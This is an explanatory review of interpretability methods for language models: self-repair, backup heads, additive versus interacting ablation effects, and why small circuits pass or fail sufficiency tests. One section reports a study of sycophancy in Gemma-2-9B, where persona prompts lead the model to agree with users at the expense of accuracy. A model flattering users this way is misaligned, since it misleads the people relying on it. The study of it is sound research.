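Gong and colleagues tested more directly whether a head's growth predicts how much of the repair it accounts for, which they measured by holding the head at its intact output after the removal. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. Growth therefore seems to be a good way to find the name-mover backups but a rather poor guide to self-repair in general. Using growth also requires the researcher to supply the set S.

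### What causes self-repair

Wang and colleagues had already found the backup name-movers in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named the wider phenomenon the Hydra effect. After an ablation, later components in a language model change their outputs and restore part of what the ablation removed. Rushing and Nanda studied the causes in 2024. Gong and colleagues list several proposed mechanisms, only one of which is another component taking over the lost function.

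One mechanism is normalisation. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. If removing a head reduces that size from 10 to 9, everything left in the stream reaches the next layer about 11% larger. The remaining evidence for the right answer has a greater effect, even though no component's function has changed.

Gong and colleagues tested this by fixing the divisors at their intact values. The known backups kept about 81% of their growth, so rescaling explains roughly a fifth of it. The AUROC rose to 0.983, because the rescaling had also made unrelated heads look like backups.

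Another mechanism is a loss of suppression. Some components reduce what earlier ones have written, so they have less to reduce when that output disappears. The two negative name-movers may work this way, which would account for part of the 1.16 that the "other heads" contributed after the regular name-movers were gone. Similarly, in anti-erasure, a component that normally erases part of another's output erases less of it.

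A loss of suppression can produce a positive excess without any backup. Suppose a head P adds 4 to the score and a second head N subtracts half of whatever P adds:

| Heads on | Score | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| P and N | 2 | – |
| N only (P removed) | 0 | 2 |
| P only (N removed) | 4 | −2 |
| neither | 0 | 2 |

The individual damages sum to zero and the joint damage is 2, so the excess is +2. Under the sign rule, P and N would count as redundant, even though N cannot do what P does. A positive excess is therefore evidence of compensation, but a researcher needs to look at what each component writes to tell whether it comes from a backup. There is such evidence for the name-movers, since the backups' direct push towards the right name nearly triples.

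### A community of heads for copying

Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports a larger case in which the combined effect can be more or less than the sum of the separate effects, depending on how one divides the set. He calculated from GPT-2 small's weights how strongly each attention head's output aligns with what each later head reads, and grouped the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads.

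In the copying task, each prompt had 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. The score was how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. Wang replaced the outputs of heads with their averages and recorded the share of the score that was lost.

| Heads removed | Share of copying lost |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% |
| 24 other heads in the community | 13.5% |
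| 4.11 and the 24 others | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

Richard Wang notes that the whole community destroys more than its parts sum to, and reads this as redundancy. That is true if one divides the community into three parts, but the result changes with two:

| Parts compared | Sum of parts | Joint loss | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
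| 4.11; the 24 others | 15.4% | 72.9% | +57.5 |
| 5 induction heads; the other 25 | 133.7% | 94.7% | −39.0 |
| 5 induction heads; 4.11; the 24 others | 76.2% | 94.7% | +18.5 |

The third excess is the sum of the first two, so it mixes two opposite relationships. Head 4.11 and the 24 others seem to replace one another, since removing either lowers performance only a little and removing both lowers it by 72.9%. The induction heads and the other 25 seem to depend on one another. A simple explanation is that several of the 25 heads supply information about the previous token, any one of them is enough, and the induction heads need this information to copy. Removing either all of these sources or the induction heads would then break the same path, so removing both would do little further damage.

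The negative excess was also unavoidable, because the two blocks separately destroyed 60.8% and 72.9% of the model's copying ability. These add up to 133.7%, and the model can hardly lose much more than 100%. This floor makes it hard to say how strong the dependence is. All these parts except 4.11 are groups of heads, so the calculation also doesn't show how the heads within each group interact.

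In other models, the excess in the two-block comparison varies in sign. It was +13.3 points in GPT-2 medium and +2.9 in GPT-2 large, but −65.9 in Pythia-160M and −41.1 in Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five induction heads reduced performance by 4.7% with the rest of the community on and by 18.0% with it off, which is the pattern expected if one group backs up the other. In Pythia-160M, removing the whole community did less damage than removing everything in it except the induction heads, so the induction heads were slightly harmful once the others were gone.

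### Pairs of heads and sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, use the opposite rule for reading joint ablations. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B. System prompts gave the model a persona that was warm, flattering or afraid of conflict. Jain and colleagues then zeroed pairs of heads and measured the change in the next-token probabilities as KL divergence. These are the results for the warm persona, with 22.9 meaning head 9 of layer 22:

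| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | strongly redundant |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | strongly redundant |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | strongly redundant |

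Removing a component together with its backup should do more damage than the sum of the two single removals, as it did for the name-movers. Jain and colleagues describe the last three pairs as backups that compensate for each other, but by the sign rule, the labels are reversed.

Reversing the labels doesn't fully explain the results either. Removing 22.11 alone had an effect of 0.011, while removing it together with 22.10 had an effect of 0.004. If both heads were steps on one path, also removing 22.10 should leave the effect about the same, but it reduced the effect by more than half. More likely, the two heads push the output in opposite directions, so removing both leaves it closer to its original value.

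Opposite pushes can give a ratio below 1 even when the effects on the logits add up exactly, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and ignores its direction. For small changes, it is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, the quantity E in Gong and colleagues' method. The variance of a sum includes a covariance, so if two heads' logit changes simply add:

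KL(both) ≈ KL(first) + KL(second) + covariance of the two changes

Two equal changes in the same direction give a ratio of 2, unrelated changes give 1, and equal and opposite changes give 0. All six ratios in the table are in this range, so the pairs may not interact at all. Testing this would require a signed score, such as the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply.

The same problem affects the larger groups. Under the warm persona, removing the six highest-priority heads together had an effect of 0.0057, hardly more than the average effect of removing one of them alone (0.0054). Jain and colleagues again infer compensation, though cancellation fits better. For the top ten heads, the ratio was 0.96 under the warm persona, 1.27 under the conflict-avoiding one and 1.48 under the flattering one.

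### Synergy measured from activity

The word "synergy" also has a meaning that involves no ablation. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, had language models write 100-token answers and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. This gives one series of numbers per head. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two series carry about their own next values, and split it into parts:

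- Redundant information is available from either head.
- Unique information is available from only one of them.
- Synergistic information is available only from both together.

They then ranked heads by how synergistic their pairings were compared with how redundant they were. Middle-layer heads were the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were the most redundant. This pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and among the expert modules of a DeepSeek model. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

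This quantity describes how activity in two heads varies together, without reference to a task score, so it can differ completely from an interaction between ablations. Two heads could be synergistic in this sense even if each adds a separate amount to the right answer. The length of an output vector also leaves out its direction, so a name-mover head that copies "Mary" and one that copies "John" could have the same recorded lengths.

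Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested their ranking with ablations. Removing heads in order, starting with the most synergistic, changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell most when the noisy heads were the most synergistic and least when they were the most redundant.

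The ranking therefore picks out heads that matter. But neither test compares the damage from removing the heads jointly to the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, so the tests don't show that the heads interact when removed. The most synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so comparing them with random heads from the whole model can't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

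### The case for additivity

A large amount of evidence suggests that effects do add up, at least approximately. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, build a method on this assumption, which they call component attribution. For one example, they ablate many random subsets of a model's components and record the output each time. They then use linear regression to find one weight per component:

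output with the set S kept ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the components in S

The fair test of an additive model is to predict the output for new random subsets of components and compare the predictions with real ablations. Later work with language models partly supports the assumption that effects add up. Bair and colleagues' additive regression found damaging heads with little compute, but ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, chose better subsets than an additive regression did.

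Additivity also appears in how models recall facts. Chughtai and colleagues report in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that several distinct mechanisms contribute to the right answer in a small set of factual prompts. Each mechanism is insufficient alone, and their contributions add up. Consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Suppose one mechanism favours words connected with the Colosseum and another favours countries, with these invented effects on the logits:

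| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words connected with the Colosseum | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Countries | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The first mechanism alone can't distinguish Italy from Rome, and the second alone can't distinguish Italy from France. Together they produce Italy, so the core needs both, even though neither affects what the other does and their effects on the logits add.

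The same example looks like synergy if the score is accuracy. If the model breaks ties at random, it is right every time with both mechanisms, half the time with either one alone, and a third of the time with neither. The pair term for kept components is 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓. Logits are usually the better scale for this question because the contributions add in the logits, before the model picks an answer.

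### Why random sets look additive and circuits do not

Random sets seldom contain all the components that perform the same function. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a random set of eleven has only about a 1 in 2,950 chance of containing all three regular name-movers, and an even smaller chance of also containing any particular group of backups. Gong and colleagues chose their set of eleven to include all of these heads. Both results can be correct because most combinations of heads interact little, but the few that form a circuit interact strongly.

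The share of components removed also matters. Suppose a researcher ablates each component independently with a 5% chance and fits one weight to each. The weight is then the component's average effect over the random settings of the others. For two components in a simple network that scores 1 or 0:

| Network | Weight of each component | Share of the score's variance that the weights explain |
|---|---|---|
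| AND (both needed) | 0.95 | 97% |
| OR (either will do) | 0.05 | 10% |

The AND pair looks almost perfectly additive because the two components are rarely off together, so the regression has little data showing that the second removal does no further damage. With both off, it would predict a score of −0.90 instead of 0.

An additive model fits the OR pair badly, but this would barely affect its overall fit to a whole network. The score drops only when both components are off, which happens in 1 of 400 runs, so the pair adds very little to the total variation. Each component gets a weight near zero, like the backup in Gong and colleagues' proof. An additive model can therefore predict random ablations well and still be badly wrong about a backup.

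Ablating more components at once makes these interactions easier to see. This may partly explain why modelling interactions helped Butler and colleagues, who ablated about half the heads at a time, while an additive model worked well for Bair and colleagues, who ablated 5% or less.

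## Why a needed core fails on its own, and how to find the cause

A core that a task needs can fail a keep-only test for four main reasons, and several may apply at once. The table includes the likely result of the four-number check, v(all) − v(core) − v(rest) + v(none), which is zero when the effects of the core and the rest are additive.

| Cause | What goes wrong when only the core is on | Four-number check | Most revealing result |
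|---|---|---|---|
| Small contributors | many weak effects outside the core are missing | about zero | the score climbs steadily as the rest returns, in any order |
| Missing preparation | the core reads inputs that other components normally prepare | positive | the score jumps once a few particular components return |
| Hidden substitutes | the core lacks a function that several outside components can each perform | zero or positive | any one of those components closes the gap, and the others then add nothing |
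| Unfair test | unnatural values, or a readout fitted to the intact model, spoil a working core | usually positive | the score changes with the replacement values or a new readout |

Small contributors need no special mechanism. In the 100-point network, the core falls short only because twenty components worth 2 points each are missing.

Missing preparation means that a core head still runs when earlier components are ablated, but on the wrong inputs.

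Hidden substitutes are components that a ranking by single ablations leaves out because each compensates when another is removed, as the backup name-movers do. The four-number check can miss them. In the network (A₁ and A₂) + (A₃ or A₄), single ablations identify only A₁ and A₂ as the core. That core scores 1, the other two components score 1 and the whole network scores 2, so the check gives zero, as it does for small contributors. Adding components back to the core distinguishes the two causes. Here, A₃ alone raises the core to the full score, and A₄ then adds nothing.

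A core can contain everything the task requires and still fail an unfair test. The scGPT factors may be a partial example, because the readout was trained with all 64 factors on.

### Four heads in Gemma 4

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) took six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer Google language model, and froze their weights. A small trained interface fed strings of bits into these layers and read out the answers. Bektursun then switched off heads by zeroing their outputs and measured the share of wrong bits, which is 0.50 for guessing.

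The core consists of four of the 192 heads in those layers. Each attends strongly to repeated words in English sentences and ranked first or second on at least one of four bit tasks when heads were ablated one at a time. The table shows two of these tasks, copying a string and recalling which item was paired with a given one.

| Heads on | Error in copying | Error in recall |
|---|---|---|
| all 192 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
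| all except the core | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| only the core | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| only four random heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.49 |

On the copying task, the intact system improves on chance by 0.28. Without the core, the other 188 heads give an improvement of 0.07, and the core alone gives none, so the remaining 0.21 appears only when both are on. Small contributions that simply add up would not produce this pattern, although error rates, like accuracy, can exaggerate interactions. Results on the other two tasks, binary addition and a simple cellular automaton, look similar.

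In recall, the 188 heads achieve 0.43 of the 0.45 gain without the core. The core is neither necessary nor sufficient for this task, so its failure in the keep-only test needs no special explanation.

Bektursun concludes that the circuits are spread over all six layers, with redundant paths that compensate for the loss of single heads. That fits recall but not copying, where removing the core leaves the system little better than chance. For copying, the likelier causes are that the core lost the heads that prepare its input and that the test was unfair, and this experiment can't separate the two. The keep-only test zeroed 188 heads but used an interface trained with those heads active. It was also too severe to rank the sets of heads, since four random heads did exactly as well as the core.

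The choice of heads is also a problem. Only two of the four ranked first or second for copying, so a different set of four may be best for that task. In recall, ablating one of the four alone had raised the error by 0.097, yet removing all four raised it by only 0.02. Bektursun attributes this to newly trained interfaces coming to rely on different heads. If so, a core chosen with one interface can be wrong for the next.

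In the recall task, patching one core head with its output from another prompt lowered accuracy from 94% to 56%, but the system did not switch to the other prompt's answer. Patching a control head had no effect. The core head is clearly involved in the task, but its output alone doesn't carry the answer.

### Forty heads that choose a diagnosis code

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) found a sharper conflict between tests. Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads, read a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, then wrote the codes that applied. A code's first letter indicates a broad clinical area, so the model chooses the area at a single token. The score is the logit of the letter the model wrote minus a combined logit for the competing letters.

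Saha Roy ran three tests on sets of heads at that token. The first replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. The second copied their outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model had chosen a different letter. The third was a keep-only test. All the numbers are shares of the original score.

| Test | 3 heads | 8 heads | 40 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost when the heads are ablated | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
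| Recovered in the other patient's summary | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Left when only these heads are on | about −0.6 | about −0.6 | about −0.6 | about −0.6 |

A loss above 1 means that the model now favours another letter, so ablating forty heads flips the decision. Copying the same forty into the other summary recovers 0.86 of it, compared with 0.04 for forty random heads. Yet a model left with only its top forty heads also chooses a different letter. (The keep-only test ranked heads separately for each summary, while the other two tests used one ranking for all summaries.)

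Saha Roy argues that averaging about 1,560 heads removes the general contents of the residual stream as well as the evidence for other letters. On this view, the core heads are necessary "on top of a broad base", and the keep-only test does not test sufficiency.

The score in the bottom row stayed flat between 3 and 100 heads, which supports the part about the base. If small contributors were the main problem, the score should have risen. The result therefore seems to depend on the 1,500 or more heads that were off, regardless of which heads were on.

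The 0.86 result doesn't justify rejecting the keep-only test, though, because the forty saved outputs came from a run with the whole model on. It shows that these outputs can determine the decision, but not that the forty heads could compute it alone.

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could replace the averages in the other 1,560 heads with those heads' outputs from another patient's summary, and let the forty recompute theirs. If the model then chose the right letter, the averages caused the earlier failure. If it still failed, the forty probably need input from the other heads.

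Heads with small contributions also matter here. Saha Roy estimates that 92 heads carry 80% of the total importance for choosing the letter. Increasing the number of heads from 40 to 100 raised recovery from 0.86 to 0.96. Some heads work against the decision, and ablating the eight that oppose it most raised the score by 36%.

### What a protein model needs besides its attention heads

Missing preparation is easiest to see in ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts it when a researcher hides the first position. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) traced this prediction to head 8 of layer 6, which reads a marker that stands before every sequence and writes a signal for methionine.

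This late head is not sufficient on its own. With every other attention head and MLP layer ablated at the hidden position, it produced methionine in 5% of sequences. An early head, head 8 of layer 1, did so in 50%. Adding the two heads' separate outputs together gave 15%, but letting the early head's output flow through the network into the late head gave 100%. The early head helps build the query that the late head uses to find the marker, and adding their outputs at the end leaves out that effect.

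Two heads were enough only because Jedryszek and Crook had ablated the other components at the hidden position alone, so the rest of the model still processed the marker normally. When they ablated at every position, they had to add early MLP layers to the attention circuit. The most common minimal set was the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4 plus the attention of layer 6. The circuit predicted methionine every time when the MLPs ran at both the marker and the hidden position, but never when they ran at only one of them.

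Even this larger circuit reproduces only part of the model's behaviour. When the hidden position was inside the protein instead of at the start, the isolated circuit predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did. The full model contains other circuits that favour other amino acids and normally outweigh the methionine signal. The circuit is therefore sufficient for predicting methionine at the start, but not for predicting it only there.

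### Animacy circuits and the search for backups

Some published circuits pass both tests, but often not with the same small set of components. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". A person should follow the first prompt, and a thing or event should follow the second. The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

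They ranked the connections in four models by estimated effect. They then removed the top 20 and separately looked for the smallest set that could restore 85% of the difference in score between the two prompts. In the table, 1 is the intact score and 0 is the score on the opposite prompt.

| Model | Score without the top 20 connections | Score without the most damaging other 20 tried | Connections needed for 85% |
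|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 1,342 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 16,806 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 4,992 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 12,017 |

Twenty connections are enough to break the behaviour, but restoring it takes between 1.7% of all connections (in Qwen) and about 13%. The 20-connection core is therefore another example of a set that is necessary but not sufficient, whereas the larger circuits are arguably both. The sufficiency test was a denoising test, which is easier to pass than a keep-only test.

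Punzo and colleagues checked for substitutes by deleting the whole circuit from the model's graph and searching again. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.001 of the behaviour. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit recovered at most 0.056.

This is good evidence against a separate second path from the verb to the answer, but weaker evidence against interchangeable parts further along. One of the highest-ranked connections carries the input into the first MLP layer, and the two prompts differ only in the verb. Deleting that connection probably cuts off every later route, including any substitutes. If the input enters through only a few connections, that would also explain why breaking the behaviour takes so few connections and restoring it takes thousands. The researchers note that the search can't rule out redundancy spread over many connections.

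The circuits only partly carry over to related prompts. When Punzo and colleagues changed only the sentences, the circuits in three models reached 70% to 95% accuracy, but Qwen's fell to 33%. When they changed only the type of answer, from common nouns to names, accuracy was 69% to 89%. When they changed both, accuracy fell to 5% to 52%, while the full models scored 84% to 94%.

### Bigram subnetworks

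In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a language model that can make bigram predictions, which are predictions of the next token based only on the current one. They treated each weight as a component and trained a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The training objective was to match bigram probabilities with as few weights as possible. They left the token embeddings unmasked.

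About 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions in every model, regardless of size. In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork had 0.17% of the non-embedding weights, and its surprisal (how improbable it rated each token) correlated at 0.959 with that of a true bigram model. Removing the bigram subnetwork made the full model repeat a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from each part of the model had almost no effect.

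However, the two results concern different tasks. The subnetwork is sufficient for bigram prediction, while the removal test shows that it is necessary for ordinary language modelling, which also uses all the earlier words. For language modelling, it is another core that is necessary but not sufficient.

Chang and Bergen suggest using a bigram subnetwork as the starting point for other keep-only tests. A researcher would add a circuit to this subnetwork and see how the predictions change, rather than test the circuit with everything else off. The subnetwork would provide some of the basic processing the circuit depends on, and its own behaviour is already known.

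### Models trained to have small circuits

The clearest case of small circuits that pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency comes from models designed to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

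For each of 20 simple tasks, a mask was trained to find the smallest set of neurons and channels that kept the task loss at 0.15 while all the others were fixed at their average values. The sets were therefore sufficient by design. They were also necessary, because removing them from the otherwise intact model severely harmed performance.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another records whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the mark's type to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, so little of the input it needs could come from outside it.

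For a circuit that counts nested brackets, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. An ordinary keep-only test doesn't allow this adjustment, so a circuit can fail it only because removing the other parts left its signal too weak.

Sparse models trained this way need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the results cover small models and simple tasks.

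### Why some sets pass and others fail

How researchers choose the set probably explains much of the difference. The heads in Gemma 4 and the factors in scGPT were selected for their effects when ablated one at a time, which favours components that matter while everything else is on. The bigram and sparse-model masks were trained to perform well with everything else off, and the animacy circuits were expanded until they passed the sufficiency test. For these masks and circuits, sufficiency is partly built into the search, so it is more informative to know how small the set is and whether removing it does damage.

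A trained mask can also create behaviour that the model didn't have. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, especially after they inserted trained embeddings, though these subnetworks matched bigram predictions less well. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

The effect of training is better established, because Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss and used the same pruning method on both. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller, but the dense model also had sufficient circuits. Sparse training therefore seems to change how many components a task needs, not whether a sufficient set exists. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives further evidence of a difference, explaining many individual weights in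 sparse models but far fewer in dense ones.

Smaller components also help because a mask over single weights can keep a little of every layer, including whatever prepares inputs for the main mechanism, which a choice of four whole heads can't do. But a tiny percentage of weights need not mean a simple mechanism, since 0.17% of Pythia 1B's weights is still more than a million numbers.

A task's simplicity does not reliably indicate whether a small core is enough to perform it. Closing a quotation is simple and has a tiny circuit, but Gemma's four heads failed at copying bits, which is also simple. Predicting methionine at the start of a protein follows a very simple rule, yet it needed three MLP layers besides attention. Apart from the comparison of sparse and dense training, these studies differ in several ways at once, so the relative importance of the other factors is uncertain.

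### The shape of the curve as components return

After a core fails alone, a researcher can switch the rest back on in steps and plot the score. The shape depends on what was missing. Suppose there are 20 components outside the core and the researcher adds them in random order, then averages over many orders. If any one of three substitutes closes the gap, the average share closed after adding j components is the chance that at least one of the three is among them:

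1 − C(17, j) / C(20, j)

If the core needs all three, it is the chance that all of them are:

C(17, j − 3) / C(20, j)

| What the core lacks | 5 added | 10 added | 15 added | 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal small contributors | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| any one of three substitutes | 60% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| all three of a group that prepares its input | 1% | 11% | 40% | 100% |

If performance rises in a straight line as components are added, that suggests small contributors. An early rise suggests substitutes, and a late rise suggests missing preparation. The order has to be random, because adding the strongest components first makes the curve rise early even when their effects are purely additive.

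Unnatural activations can also produce a late rise, since the network returns to its usual state only when most components are restored. The individual runs help to distinguish this cause from missing preparation. If preparation is missing, the score jumps when the last of a few particular components is restored, and adding just those components to the core should close the gap, as adding the MLPs did in the protein model. If the disturbance is general, the score depends mainly on how many components are on, and no small group is enough to close the gap.

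A test can easily stop at sets that are too small. The flat row in the diagnosis-code study covers sets of up to 100 heads, or 6% of the total, so it shows only the start of the curve.

### An order for the tests

The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and a graded score such as the logit difference suits them better than accuracy.

1. Remove the whole core at once. If the score stays above the threshold, the core isn't necessary and there is no puzzle to solve, as with recall in Gemma 4.

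2. Keep the core alone, and also measure the score with everything off. A four-number result near zero points to small contributors or hidden substitutes. A clearly positive one points to missing preparation or an unfair test, and sometimes to substitutes that feed the core. A negative one means that the core and the rest can do some of the same work, or that they interfere with each other.

3. Repeat both tests with random sets of the same size from the same layers. If removing random sets does as much damage, the core isn't special. If the core and the random sets all score at the floor when kept alone, the test is too severe to rank them. The researcher can then switch on a random half of the other components and measure how much the core adds to that.

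4. Add the rest back in steps, in several random orders, and read the curve. If it rises early, remove the suspected substitutes together from the intact model to see whether the task depends on them. If it rises late, start with the early layers and the MLPs, and add them to the core on their own.

5. Change the replacement values. If the core fails with zeros or averages but passes with values from a similar prompt, the earlier failure came at least partly from the test. The similar prompt should not give away part of the answer. If the core still fails with natural values, but its saved outputs from the intact model restore the answer, missing preparation is the likelier cause.

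6. Refit the readout with only the core on, and test it on new data. If the score recovers, the core had the information and the old readout couldn't use it. If the score stays low, the core probably lacks something the task needs, although a more flexible readout might still find it. The same refit on random sets and on a network with random weights shows how much the readout can learn by itself. In Bektursun's experiments, training an interface around a random network lowered the copying error from 0.50 to about 0.30, compared with 0.18 for Gemma's own layers. A refitted core would have to do clearly better than 0.30 before its heads deserved the credit.
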